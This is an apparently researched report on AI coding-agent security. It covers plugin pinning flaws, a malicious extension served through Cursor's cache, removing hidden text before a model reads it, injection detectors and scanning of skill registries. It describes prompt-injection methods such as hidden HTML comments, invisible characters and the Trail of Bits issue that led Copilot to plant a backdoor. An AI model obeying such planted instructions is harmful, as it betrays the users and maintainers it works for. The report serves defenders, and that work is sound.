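Updating Claude Code or Codex adds the missing check, but it may not remove an altered plugin that the older version installed. Reinstalling each plugin afterwards should make the agent fetch the code again and compare it with the pin.

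### What AIR's figures count

In its title, AIR refers to "millions of agents affected", which seems to mean everyone who uses one of the four products. But an attacker also had to control the repository of a pinned plugin, and, except in Gemini CLI, that repository had to be hosted somewhere other than GitHub. AIR doesn't estimate how many installations met these conditions, and they may be a small share of the total.

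The introduction to the Plugin4Shell article summarises earlier AIR research, called SkillJacking, which reported 925 hijacked skills and 134,000 affected agents. The skills were already in use, and someone other than the maintainer could take over their repositories. AIR writes that the skills "were hijacked", but doesn't make clear in the summary whether criminals did this or its researchers did it as a demonstration. The 134,000 figure is the number of agents affected by the takeovers, not the number of computers that ran malicious code. The introduction also mentions over 26,000 agents that AIR says it controlled through a malicious skill it built as an experiment.

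None of these figures measures Plugin4Shell, and AIR does not report that anyone used the flaw in a real attack. The earlier research is still relevant because it suggests that taking control of a repository is a realistic first step in an attack. Pinning is the standard protection against such takeovers, so a flaw in pinning matters more if repositories often change owners.

AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in AI agents. This is hard to accept unless "supply-chain vulnerability" is defined narrowly, because the unauthorised Cline release came seven months earlier.

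### The altered Claude Code extension

The October incident did reach users. Cursor users can add extensions made for VS Code, including Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which brings Claude Code into the editor. Cursor takes these extensions from Open VSX, an independent catalogue, and serves them from its own cache. On 29 October 2026, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, that cache supplied altered copies of the Claude Code extension.

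Cursor's *Security notice*, dated the same day, at first named only version 2.1.313 and said there was no evidence that other versions were affected. A revised notice, published in Japanese as *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, adds version 2.1.312 and specifies the Windows and macOS builds. A developer with version 2.1.312 who read only the first notice would have wrongly felt safe.

The attack involved no prompt injection. The attacker had added ordinary program code to the extension, and this code did two things.

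It collected information about the computer and its owner, including the username, the folders in use, the email address set in Git and the names of environment variables. It did not collect the variables' values, but an attacker can learn from the names alone which services a developer has keys for, and so which computers are worth attacking again.

The code also tried to let the attacker log in again later through SSH, the usual system for logging in to a computer remotely. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys the computer accepts, tried to turn on the computer's SSH service, and tried to open a tunnel, an outgoing connection through which the attacker could log in. Background scripts retried the tunnel about every 60 seconds. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also reported the information gathering and the attempted tunnel.

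According to Cursor, the back door failed on most computers because the attacker's code contained errors and because switching on the SSH service requires administrator rights. The administrator requirement wouldn't protect a developer who had already switched the service on, so people who use remote login have more reason for caution than the notice suggests. Cursor had the hosting company take the attacker's server offline.

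Cursor says at most 5,000 users were affected, and it is the only source for that figure. The figure counts people who requested the specific cached versions that day, so it is an upper limit on how many received the malicious code, and fewer may have run it.

Removing the extension may not be enough, because the background scripts are separate files that keep running. Cursor provides a command to check for the attacker's key, along with scripts to remove the key, the background files and the extension. It also tells affected users to use a different machine to replace any credentials that were accessible from the affected computer. This is sensible because, although the code itself took no passwords, any attacker who got in through the tunnel could have taken them later.

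### How the attacker reached the cache

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces the attack to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran AI models for Cursor. Cursor had given Fireworks an access key to a store of coding-agent traces, which are records of what users asked and what the agent did. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker copied the traces. Most were from 2025, and all came from users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode.

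The key could only read that one store, but some traces contained other credentials that nobody had removed. With these, the attacker entered online services that Cursor's staff used and found more data, including archived source code and credentials that customers had sent to the support team. One stolen credential gave access to the extension cache. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l'origine d'une cyberattaque* (2026) summarises the report by saying that the key let the attackers reach several internal systems and customer data, which leaves out the credentials found in the traces.

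The traces are a weak point that other companies probably share. When a coding agent opens a settings file containing a key, the key enters its context and may remain in a record of the session. Cursor says less than 0.01% of its customers had keys exposed this way, but the attacker needed only a few working keys.

The attacker put the malicious files directly on the cache, bypassing any control that applies when a publisher submits a new version. Arghire and Cursor both say the attacker "published" the extension to Cursor's marketplace, which could wrongly suggest that someone had taken over Anthropic's publishing account or got a bad version through a review. Cursor says that Anthropic did not publish the copies and that the attack involved no vulnerability in Anthropic's product. It also says that Open VSX never held the malware, so a developer who downloaded the same extension there that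 morning would have received a clean copy.

The attack did not affect the Cursor Marketplace, a separate catalogue of plugins for Cursor's agent. Cursor found no other altered extensions in its extension catalogue. It last saw activity by the attacker on 1 November, and blocked it.

### Which protections would have helped

With Plugin4Shell, the marketplace recorded the right version and the agent failed to compare it with what arrived. In the Cursor incident, the publisher and the original catalogue were both clean, and the distributor served a false copy. Three common protections would therefore have worked differently in the two cases:

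| Protection | Plugin4Shell | Altered Claude Code extension |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a hash | Stops the swap | Stops the altered copy if the expected hash comes from outside the compromised system |
| Checking the publisher's signature | Helps only if the attacker lacks the publisher's signing key | Stops the altered copy if the editor insists on Anthropic's signature |
| Delaying updates | Helps little | Would probably have avoided the attack, depending on how the delay works |

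Checking the commit hash is enough to fix Plugin4Shell, because the catalogue already contained the correct hash and the attacker who controlled the plugin's repository couldn't change it. An editor can check a downloaded extension the same way, using a hash of the package file instead, but it must get the expected hash from a source the attacker can't change. If Cursor's editor had taken the hash from the same cache as the file, the attacker could have replaced both. A hash from Open VSX or Anthropic would have exposed the altered copies, since neither source had been altered.

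**Publisher signatures.** A publisher signs a package with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key approved those exact files. Signatures suit the Cursor incident well because the attacker could write to the cache but, as far as Cursor's account shows, had none of Anthropic's keys. The editor would also have to refuse unsigned packages, or the attacker could leave the signature out. Cursor's list of completed repairs includes replacing its credentials, checking the other extensions and rebuilding the extension store, but not a new signature check in the editor.

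Signatures are less reliable against Plugin4Shell, because the attacker may be the publisher, who can sign the malicious version too. A signature would help if the attacker had stolen only the account that controls the repository, or had taken over an abandoned one, but only if the agent had stored the previous publisher's key and rejected a different one. It would not help if the publisher's own release workflow signed the malicious version, as happened to TanStack in May.

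With **delayed updates**, an agent or editor installs a new version only after it has been public for a set time, in the hope that someone else will find any problem first. The altered extension was available for about 11 hours and the unauthorised version of Cline for about eight, so a one-day delay would have been long enough for both. It would have been far too short for TrojanPony, which spread for months before AIR described it.

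A delay also has to begin when the exact file first appears. Cursor describes the malicious files as unauthorised "copies" of Anthropic's extension, which suggests that they replaced or imitated genuine versions with the same numbers. If the editor measured the delay from Anthropic's release date, it might have accepted an altered file at once because the genuine version was already old enough. Delays are a poor defence against Plugin4Shell for the same reason. An agent that checked the age of the pinned commit would find an old, reviewed version, but the code it installed could be minutes old.

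Delaying updates also delays fixes. A company that held back every new version of Claude Code for two weeks would have run the version without the pin check for two weeks longer than necessary. It could exempt security fixes from the delay, but only if the vendor identifies them, and Anthropic's release notes for 2.1.179 did not indicate that the version contained one.

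## Removing hidden content before the model reads it

A hash can confirm that a plugin is the approved version, but it doesn't protect against text that strangers write in comments or web pages. The agent's software can remove hidden content from that text before the model reads it, as GitHub and Anthropic do in several products. In tests, simple rules stopped most attacks that relied on hidden text but had almost no effect on visible instructions. The rules also delete text that people hid for ordinary reasons.

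### A removal pipeline, step by step

The filter runs after the agent's software fetches a text and before the text enters the context:

1. It parses the source, splitting it into headings, paragraphs, code blocks, comments and other parts. Searching for comment markers alone would be unreliable, because a tutorial may show a comment inside a code block, where readers can see it.
2. It deletes the comments.
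3. It drops elements that a person could not see, such as a paragraph that the styling hides or text in the colour of its background.
4. It removes invisible Unicode characters, or flags the text so that someone can check it.
5. It passes on the remainder.

The README of the imaginary date tool, with its comment about the logo, would go through the steps like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Parse | Heading, paragraph, comment, paragraph |
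| 2. Delete comments | Heading, paragraph, paragraph |
| 3. Drop unseen elements | No change, since nothing in the file uses styling |
| 4. Check for invisible characters | No change, since the file has none |
| 5. Pass on | The model receives the text below |

```markdown
# Date helper

Converts dates to the ISO format.

Run the tests before you send a change.
```

The model now receives what a visitor to the page sees.

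The third step is the hardest because visibility depends on where people read the text. GitHub's website removes styling from a README, as Nakibly and Babo point out, but package registries, documentation sites and editor previews may apply it. The same paragraph can therefore be visible on GitHub and hidden elsewhere, and the filter has to be designed for one of these displays.

Removing hidden content also has to come before any conversion to plain text, because the conversion can erase the signs that a paragraph was hidden. Khodayari and colleagues saw the most successful injections in plain text.

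In the fourth step, flagging can be safer than removal. *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (Ghadamyari and Habibi, 2026) tested 109 pages on which invisible characters broke up the words of an instruction. The characters confused the model, which followed the instruction on only one page, but it did so on 35 after a filter removed them. An earlier benchmark, *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026), found that removing such characters reduced successful attacks from 23.2% to 7.8%. The effect presumably depends on whether the model could already read the text with the characters in it. In either case, invisible characters in the middle of ordinary English words are a reason to hold the text back.

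Developers who build their own agents can use the open-source library *agent-input-sanitizer*, available on jsDelivr. It removes invisible characters and HTML that people can't see, and flags web addresses that could be used to send data out.

### What GitHub's and Anthropic's products remove

Each product filters only some of the text that its model receives:

| Product | Text it filters | What it removes |
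|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Issues and pull request comments | Hidden characters and HTML comments |
| Claude Code Action | Content from GitHub | HTML comments, invisible characters, image descriptions, hidden HTML attributes and HTML entities (codes that stand for characters) |
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md files that load automatically | HTML comments in blocks of their own, except in code examples |
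| GitHub's MCP server | Titles and bodies, such as those of issues | Invisible characters, HTML outside a permitted list and suspicious labels on code blocks |

Claude Code's rule is more a convenience than a defence. Anthropic presents it as a way to leave notes for human maintainers without taking up context space.

Claude Code Action has the broadest documented filter of the four. Anthropic warns that new ways around the filter may appear, and recommends reading the raw text of every outside contribution before Claude processes it.

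There seems to be no equivalent public statement for Codex, Gemini CLI or Cursor. Their users should assume that the model receives hidden text until they have tested it. A team can test this by putting a harmless, unusual word in an HTML comment and asking the agent whether the word occurs. The test has to cover each way the agent can get the text, because a product may filter an issue in the initial prompt but not when a tool fetches the same issue.

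### The Trail of Bits test and the comment that got through

In August 2025, Trail of Bits set out to make Copilot's coding agent add a back door to a small web application. The attack needed text in an issue that Copilot would read but a maintainer would not see. HTML comments would not work because GitHub removed them before passing the issue to Copilot. An image description would have reached the model but left an odd blank space on the page. The researchers then found another formatting feature whose contents were hidden on GitHub's page but not fully removed by its filter.

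The issue looked to a maintainer like a request for Spanish and French translations. Copilot added them, but it also followed the hidden instructions and ran the researchers' script. Its pull request contained a back door in the file that records the exact source of each dependency. Reviewers seldom read that file closely.

The filter failed because it removed certain known hiding places and let other markup through. A filter that keeps only a short list of permitted elements is safer, since it also removes markup its developers didn't anticipate. GitHub's MCP server now works this way. Trail of Bits does not report whether GitHub changed the filter for Copilot.

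Guan's 2026 attack on Copilot Agent is harder to explain, because it used an ordinary HTML comment, which GitHub says it does not pass on. Both accounts could be accurate if the filter removed the comment from the agent's first prompt but a tool later fetched the original issue. Claude Code works in a similar way, filtering CLAUDE.md only when the file loads automatically. This explanation might also account for GitHub's initial failure to reproduce the attack, but the published accounts don't confirm it.

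GitHub's other rule prevents the agent from seeing comments by people without write access. It would not have helped, because Guan's hidden text was in the issue itself.

### How well fixed rules work

The most relevant test for coding agents is Nakibly and Babo's replay of the 43 hidden attacks from GitHub, in which the tools recorded commands without running them. GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model to follow any of the attacks. It followed eight when HTML comments were left in and none when they were removed.

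Removal also helped models that had resisted the attacks. Claude Opus 5.5 left 22 of the 43 original issues unanswered, but only six of the cleaned ones. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the number fell from 16 to four. A refusal protects the project's keys but leaves the issue unlabelled, so an attacker who fails to steal anything can still stop the agent from working. Each model had only one attempt per issue, but both drops are large.

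All 43 attacks were in HTML comments because Nakibly and Babo searched issues and pull requests only for those. The test therefore can't show how well a filter handles attacks hidden elsewhere or written in visible text. Two studies of assistants that answer questions from web pages cover some of these cases.

Guo and Wei built 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts, with harmful instructions in different places. Removing hidden HTML and risky attributes alone cut successful attacks from 24.9% to 13.1%. It worked best on text positioned off the screen, where the rate fell from 30.1% to 9.8%, and hardly at all on the labels that screen readers use. The instructions were visible on about half of the pages, which may explain why the rates did not fall further.

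Ghadamyari and Habibi built a similar collection from Reddit threads. Removing hidden elements and invisible characters cut the attack success rate from 27.9% to 13.1%. The rate fell to zero for instructions in hidden HTML elements, while visible instructions succeeded about as often as before. A larger model was no safer, and without filtering it followed 57.4% of the attacks.

The defenses had little effect on ordinary questions in both studies. The share of questions that Guo and Wei's assistant could answer fell by about 2 percentage points, and removing hidden HTML increased the typical response time by 3.1%. In the other study, the share of answers that addressed the question fell from 87.3% to 85.6%, although that configuration also asked the model to cite its sources. These assistants used small or fairly old models and had no tools, so the percentages don't apply to a current coding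 agent. The difference between hidden and visible text probably does, because it follows from what the rules remove.

### Models that look for instructions

A removal rule deletes text that a person could not see. A detector uses the meaning of the text to flag likely instructions to the model, so it can also catch visible attacks. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a detector that compared the meaning of texts reduced the attack success rate from 73.2% to 41.0%. It caught obvious attempts but was less reliable on those that resembled harmless content.

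Later detectors did better, but some of them interfered with normal work. Ghadamyari and Habibi added two detectors to their removal rules, a small model and a large general-purpose one. *CT0* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity, tested two guard models on simulated office tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a detector called PIGuard with the much stronger model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

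| Test | Detector | Successful attacks | Effect on harmless text or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghadamyari and Habibi | Small model | 13.6% → 5.7% | Wrongly dropped 2.2% of harmless pages with instructions for people |
| Ghadamyari and Habibi | Large model | 13.6% → 0.4% | Wrongly dropped 18.3% of such pages |
| *CT0* | First guard | 16 → 4 of 64 | Completed tasks fell from 23 to 13 of 32 |
| *CT0* | Second guard | 16 → 2 of 64 | Completed tasks fell from 23 to 22 of 32 |
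| *AutoDojo* | PIGuard | Under 10% → 0.0% | Completed tasks fell from 89.5% to 54.4% |

The false alarms in the first two rows matter especially to developers because installation guides and READMEs consist largely of instructions for people. A detector that drops nearly one in five such pages would often leave a coding agent without the documentation it needs. PIGuard is hard to justify for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which resisted more than 90% of the fixed attacks without it.

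Attackers can also adapt to a detector. When *AutoDojo* generated new attacks against PIGuard, 8.2% succeeded. Attacks against Ghadamyari and Habibi's small detector succeeded less often, even when another model could rewrite each one up to eight times with access to the detector's score. All the rewritten attacks scored low enough to pass, but only 3.5% worked, because wording that no longer addressed the target model also stopped influencing it.

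A detector built on a language model has to read the attack, and may follow it. Ghadamyari and Habibi's large detector repeated a planted marker phrase in 146 of its 1,529 replies on attack pages. Pattern matching avoids this problem but can also disrupt the agent's work. In the *CT0* test, a filter with fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 attacked tasks, down from 42.

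*SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules to remove passages that look like instructions, but keeps a copy as evidence. When the agent later wants to send an email or a payment, the system checks where the recipient came from and won't approve one that appears only in the removed text. In the tests, a standard attack never redirected an action to the attacker's target. This check suits actions with a clear recipient, but a coding agent often runs commands that have none.

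Another option is to keep all the text but present it differently. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, converted everything an agent's tools returned into pictures of text, on the theory that models learn to obey written instructions mainly as text. The models could still read the content but followed planted instructions less often. On one set of tasks, the success rate of the strongest attacks, including some by human experts, fell from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. But on a standard test of repairing real software, both models solved 9 to 10 percentage points fewer problems, while a third model did no worse. Programming depends on exact characters, which are easier to misread in a picture.

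### What removal takes away

The comment in the date tool's README is a note to maintainers that the logo will move in March. An agent asked to check the logo's address would need that note, but the filter deletes it.

On GitHub, such losses would be far more common than attacks. Most of the hidden texts that Nakibly and Babo found were projects' notes to their own agents. Another 374 influenced what an AI wrote, and about 40% of these configured a team's code reviewer. Forty-three asked for reviews in Japanese. A further 345 set limits for agents or asked them to identify themselves. The OpenHands projects, for instance, use a hidden line in their pull request template to tell agents not to edit the section where a person vouches for the testing.

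Nakibly and Babo recommend that the software remove hidden text written by outsiders and keep hidden text written by the project's members and bots. This filter would have covered most of the attacks they collected, but it has two weaknesses. Hidden text from an attacker using a stolen maintainer account would pass the filter. The filter would also remove some of the project's own hidden notes, because GitHub copies the project's template into each new pull request and an outsider who opens one appears to have written them. Comparing the text with the template would solve the second problem. For anything that grants permission, Nakibly and Babo prefer a visible label that only maintainers can set, since anyone can imitate a hidden note.

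**Accessibility text.** Filtering out hidden content can also remove image descriptions and labels for icon-only buttons, which both blind readers and text-based agents rely on. If a bug report includes a screenshot of an error with a description in its alt text, Claude Code Action's filter removes that description. A filter that drops all off-screen text would also remove text that web designers put there for screen readers.

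**Invisible characters.** Persian needs a zero-width character to keep certain letters from joining, and many emoji consist of several symbols linked by another zero-width character. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales are encoded with the same invisible "tag" characters that can spell out a hidden message. The filter in GitHub's MCP server deletes the character used in Persian and the tags but keeps the emoji joiner, so it preserves most emoji but breaks some Persian words and these three flags. Graves recommends targeting only the specific sequences that can encode a message, since targeting broader groups of characters is likely to cause false alarms. Nakibly and Babo decoded the invisible characters in 1,777 popular READMEs, and only one README contained an instruction for an agent reading the page.

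Filtering causes a further problem for coding agents because they edit some of what they read. If an agent receives a filtered copy of a file and writes the whole file back, it deletes the filtered comments and invisible characters from the original, unasked. If it tries to replace an exact passage, the passage may not match the original. Filtering therefore suits issues and web pages, which the agent only reads, better than files it has to edit.

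### Visible attacks and human review

An attacker can also write the instructions in plain view, and a filter for hidden content would pass them on unchanged. Two of the three agents in Guan's research followed malicious instructions in visible text, and the instructions in the Downloads folder's AGENTS.md were visible too. In one case Microsoft describes, someone presented an attack on a documentation project as a feature request for "diagnostic telemetry".

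Removing hidden content still helps, because it restores a person's ability to review what the model reads. A maintainer who reads an issue before assigning it to an agent can make a sound decision only if the agent receives the same text. Trail of Bits hid its instructions because it expected that a maintainer who saw them would probably not assign Copilot. For skills, Wang and colleagues similarly advise developers to strip hidden text or make everything the model receives available for review.

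This benefit depends on somebody reading the text. It applies when an agent waits for a maintainer's approval, but not when it starts as soon as a stranger posts an issue. It is also limited for long documents, since few people will read a whole installation guide before giving its address to an agent.

### Showing the raw text or a warning

A product could show people the raw text instead of removing anything. This preserves every useful comment and lets a reviewer see what the model will get. But raw HTML is tiring to read and may not reveal invisible characters, and showing it doesn't protect an agent that runs unattended.

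Warnings take less effort, but only if they are rare. GitHub's warning about hidden Unicode characters in files can work because few files contain suspicious ones. A similar warning for HTML comments would soon lose its value. Nakibly and Babo found hidden text in 4.9 million issues, pull requests and comments, even after excluding the markers that common bots leave. Only 43 contained an attack, so maintainers would see about 114,000 warnings for each attack.

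The methods work better together. The software can remove hidden text before the model reads it and show the removed passages to the person who starts the agent, who can restore a useful note with one click. To keep the list of removed passages short, the software can leave out those that match the project's templates or come from the project's bots. In an unattended workflow, the safer default is to remove outsiders' hidden text and save a copy for the maintainers to inspect later.

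## Vetting skills and plugins

Most known malicious skills state their instructions openly, so catching them depends on vetting. ClawHub and the main plugin marketplaces now check what they list, but ClawHub's scanners disagree with each other on more than a third of its skills and often disagree with human reviewers. Because malicious skills are rare, even a fairly accurate scanner can produce far more false alarms than catches.

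### What each kind of check inspects

A registry or marketplace can combine five kinds of check:

| Check | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Code and text, searched for suspicious patterns without running anything | Harm that depends on context |
| Malware engines | Files, compared with known malware and its typical features | New programs, and skills that contain only written instructions |
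| Language-model review | Whether the instructions and code fit the skill's stated purpose | Harmful steps that seem to fit the purpose |
| Sandbox execution | What the skill does when it runs in isolation | Anything that doesn't happen during the test |
| Human review | Whatever the reviewer has time to read | Details in long packages |

Static analysis is fast, but it doesn't show why a skill does something. A script that reads an access key and contacts a server may be stealing the key or deploying a website. Rules that search ordinary prose are especially unreliable. Li and colleagues searched SKILL.md files for commands that put a secret into an environment variable and got 2,232 matches. Almost all were false positives, because the rule also matched security warnings and placeholder text.

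VirusTotal scans a file with dozens of antivirus engines and shows how many flag it as malicious. This works best for programs that somebody has already identified. VirusTotal's Code Insight feature can also use a language model to read a complete skill. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* reports that OpenClaw adopted this feature for ClawHub in February.

A language model can compare what a skill does with its purpose, as ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, does. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's name, summary, requested access and contents match what a user would reasonably expect. For example, a skill that publishes articles needs access to an account, but one that counts words does not. Like a model that screens for injections, the reviewing model can be influenced by the text it reads.

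Running a skill in a sandbox is the only automated check that shows what the skill does. It takes more time and computing power than reading the files, and it needs realistic conditions, such as fake credentials for the skill to steal. ClawHub notes on its audit pages that ClawScan does not execute the skill, so ClawScan won't detect a skill downloading a harmful program, although it may detect the instruction to download one.

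Human reviewers can follow a link, question the publisher or work out what an unusual program does, but they are slow. Two members of Li's team spent about two person-months labelling the cases in their study, including 3,428 that their main detectors had flagged. Experts also disagree. When the two reviewers judged the same 848 possible flaws in skills' code, their agreement was 0.645, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They differed mainly over whether the agent or the person who set up the skill controlled a particular setting.

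### How often ClawHub's scanners were right

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, September 2026) tested the three scanners that ClawHub was using in June: one based on a language model, a static analyser and VirusTotal. ClawHub listed 65,175 skills at the time, and 61,990 of them had a usable result from all three scanners.

The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of these skills, or 38%. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446. The language model alone accounted for 15,874. Disagreement doesn't prove that any scanner made a mistake, since each looks for different things, so Xiong and Zhang compared the results with human judgement:

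1. They looked for skills whose latest version exactly matched a copy in an archive from March, so that the reviewers would see the same files as the scanners. Only 276 skills qualified.
2. From these they drew 180 cases, 80 that at least one scanner had flagged and 100 that none had.
3. Two reviewers judged every case independently, without seeing the scanners' results, and then discussed their disagreements.

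The reviewers flagged 69 of the 180 skills. A flag meant they had found a definite concern, for example about privacy or money, that a person should look into. It did not mean the skill was malicious. The scanners' flags were similarly cautious, and the language model labelled 22,862 skills "suspicious" but only one "malicious".

The next table compares each scanner with the reviewers. The percentages are weighted to represent all 276 skills.

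| Scanner | Reviewers' concerns that it found (sensitivity) | Its flags that reviewers agreed with (precision) | Acceptable skills that it flagged (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% | 18.72% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 74.84% | 4.62% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% | 15.46% |

The language model found the most concerns but also flagged almost one in five acceptable skills. Static analysis raised few false alarms but missed nearly four fifths of the concerns. VirusTotal's sensitivity was low partly because the standard counts careless handling of private data in legitimate skills as a concern, and antivirus engines aren't designed to detect that.

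Even among the skills that none of the three scanners had flagged, the reviewers thought 24.16% needed a closer look.

These figures don't measure the share of malware that ClawHub catches, because the reviewers defined a concern so broadly. They may not apply to the rest of the registry, either. All 276 skills had stayed unchanged since March, while most of the skills listed in June were created in March and April. The sample is also small, so the language model's true sensitivity in this group could plausibly be between 53% and 70%.

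Users can't count on each other to vet skills. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had any comments. A star doesn't show that anyone read the files. Of the skills whose text the researchers could read, 85.06% mentioned at least one sensitive ability, most often running shell commands or using the network. The researchers detected these abilities almost entirely by matching words and phrases, so the figure indicates how much there is to review but is weak evidence of how much of it is dangerous.

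The most popular tenth of the skills in the registry accounted for 46.93% of downloads. A registry with few human reviewers could cover nearly half of all downloads by reviewing those skills first. It would still need automated checks for new skills, which have few downloads at first whether or not they are malicious.

### Why most alerts can be false

Xiong and Zhang's reviewers found concerns in more than a third of the skills they judged. Outright malicious skills are much rarer. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 among 98,380 skills in two other registries, and at that rate an alert is much more likely to be a false alarm.

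Imagine a registry with 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious. Its scanner detects 60% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The 5% is an assumption for the sake of the example. The results are:

- Malicious skills caught: 160 × 0.60 = 96
- False alarms: 99,840 × 0.05 = 4,992
- Share of alerts that are right: 96 ÷ (96 + 4,992) = 1.9%

So about 2% of the alerts are right, even though the scanner judges 95% of the harmless skills correctly. At ten minutes per alert, a person would need 848 hours to check them all. Blocking every flagged skill automatically would save that work, but the registry would reject 52 honest skills for each malicious one.

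A better detection rate hardly changes this, as the second row below shows. Reducing false alarms helps much more:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Malicious skills caught | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 96 | 4,992 | 1.9% |
| 100% | 5% | 160 | 4,992 | 3.1% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 96 | 499 | 16% |

Software registry operators have the same problem. Xiong and Zhang cite earlier research in which administrators wanted a false-alarm rate close to zero, but the malware detectors tested could not achieve it.

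A clean scan result also adds little assurance in this example. One skill in 625 is malicious before the scan, compared with about one in 1,480 among the skills that pass. The scan cuts the risk by more than half, but the risk was already low, and 64 malicious skills are still available.

The calculation depends on the share of skills in the registry that are malicious. Koi found that nearly 12% of skills on ClawHub were malicious during the ClawHavoc uploads. At that rate, about 62% of the same scanner's alerts would be correct. A registry could reasonably block flagged skills automatically during such an attack and go back to human review afterwards.

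### Flaws in honest skills

A skill can put its user at risk even if its author meant no harm. In their November 2026 study of all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, Li and colleagues looked for unintended flaws rather than malware. Their software flagged 848 skills in which input from the agent might reach code that runs commands. They read the code and confirmed the flaw in 315, so almost two thirds of the flagged skills were false positives.

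One of the confirmed skills analyses e-books by sending excerpts to a language model, which writes a small program for finding the chapters. The skill then runs that program. An instruction hidden in the text of a book could make the model add harmful code, which would run with access to the user's keys. A malware engine can't detect this code in advance, because it doesn't exist until somebody opens the book with the skill.

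The researchers also tested whether a language model could confirm these flaws, but it could not replace manual review. When given the whole function containing the suspected flaw, the model was right about 66.5% of the flaws it reported but found only 63.5% of the real ones. When given only the lines around the suspicious command, it found 90.5% of the real flaws, but more of its reports were wrong.

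In a test with a live agent, a planted command ran with 97 of 200 flagged skills (48.5%), nearly always in the agent's own shell. More than half of those 97 skills had no confirmed flaw.

To count the attacks that depended on a flaw in the skill, the researchers replaced the agent's shell with a tool that starts a program and passes its inputs as plain text. The planted command then ran with only 10 of the 97 skills (5.0% of the original 200), because only those had a flaw of their own that the command could reach.

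The agent was GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, and a current model might refuse more often. In a smaller trial, the stronger GPT-4o rejected values that were obviously code but still passed on values that looked like ordinary inputs. The attack through the shell is possible in any agent that builds commands from unsanitized text it has read.

Vetting can do little about attacks through the shell. Agent makers can prevent them by passing inputs to skills without using a shell, which requires no changes to the skills. A registry's job is to find skills with flaws in their own code. In a controlled test, the researchers exploited 21 of 22 such flaws but none of 14 known vulnerabilities in the outside software that skills depended on. They advise registries to rank alerts about a skill's own code above the dependency alerts that many ordinary scanners produce in large numbers.

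They also recommend checking for outdated software when an author publishes a skill, since few authors return to fix it. Six months after the first scan, 88.7% of the known vulnerabilities remained, and authors had upgraded or removed the affected software in only 1.7% of cases. More than half of these skills had received a new version in the meantime, so a registry could have asked for the fix before accepting the update. A registry could also group near-identical copies of a skill so that one finding covers them all.

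### SKILLLITE, a proposed improvement

Some companies don't want to send their private skills to an outside service for review. They could run a small language model on their own computers, but small models tend to overlook harmful behaviour scattered across several files. Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, propose giving the model less to do at once. Their system works in four steps:

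1. Ordinary software searches every file for sensitive actions, such as reading credentials, contacting a server or avoiding the user's approval. It also decodes some kinds of concealed content.
2. The language model reads SKILL.md and lists the abilities that the skill's stated purpose should require. A skill for deploying software would be expected to use the network, for example, but a skill for processing documents would not.
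3. The software puts each finding into a report, together with the surrounding code and the expected abilities.
4. The model reads the report and decides whether the skill is malicious. It considers whether each action is necessary, whether the files contain an innocent explanation, and whether actions that look harmless separately are harmful together.

The researchers tested the system on the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had found in public registries, along with 299 harmless ones. They ran it on a small version of Google's Gemma 4 and gave most of the competing scanners the same model:

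| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged | Seconds per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILLLITE | 26.3% | 4.8% | 19.4 |
| Tencent's A.I.G | 12.7% | 16.7% | 94.2 |
| Skill Vetter | 10.8% | 23.8% | 31.7 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with language model | 18.5% | 26.4% | 20.1 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, fixed rules only | 92.8% | 4.4% | 0.1 |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector, with language model | 79.1% | 20.7% | 6.8 |

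SKILLLITE raised far fewer false alarms than the other scanners that caught most of the malicious skills, but it missed more than a quarter of the malicious skills. Tencent's scanner caught more and scored nearly as well on the researchers' combined measure of both kinds of error (0.797 against SKILLLITE's 0.807). ClawHub uses Tencent's and NVIDIA's scanners, but these results don't show how well they perform there. NVIDIA's scanner ran on GPT-4.1 nano in this test, and a stronger model could improve either scanner.

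On two larger benchmarks, SKILLLITE missed 13.2% and 3.9% of the malicious skills, with a false-alarm rate of about 5% on each. Without the step that works out a skill's purpose, it missed 70.8% on the second benchmark instead of 3.9%. The model apparently needed a description of normal behaviour to detect most of the malicious skills.

Ou and colleagues say that the behaviour of the skills SKILLLITE missed often seemed consistent with their stated purpose. SKILLLITE also reads files without running them, so it can't detect behaviour that appears only at runtime. Attackers adapt once they learn what scanners look for.

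In the hypothetical registry with 160 malicious skills, SKILLLITE would catch 118 of them and raise about 4,800 false alarms at its rates from the first test. Only 2.4% of its alerts would be correct, slightly more than in the original example, so it is more useful for deciding which skills a person should read first than for blocking skills on its own. It gives a reason and evidence from the files for each decision, which should speed up the person's review.

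### What the marketplaces now require

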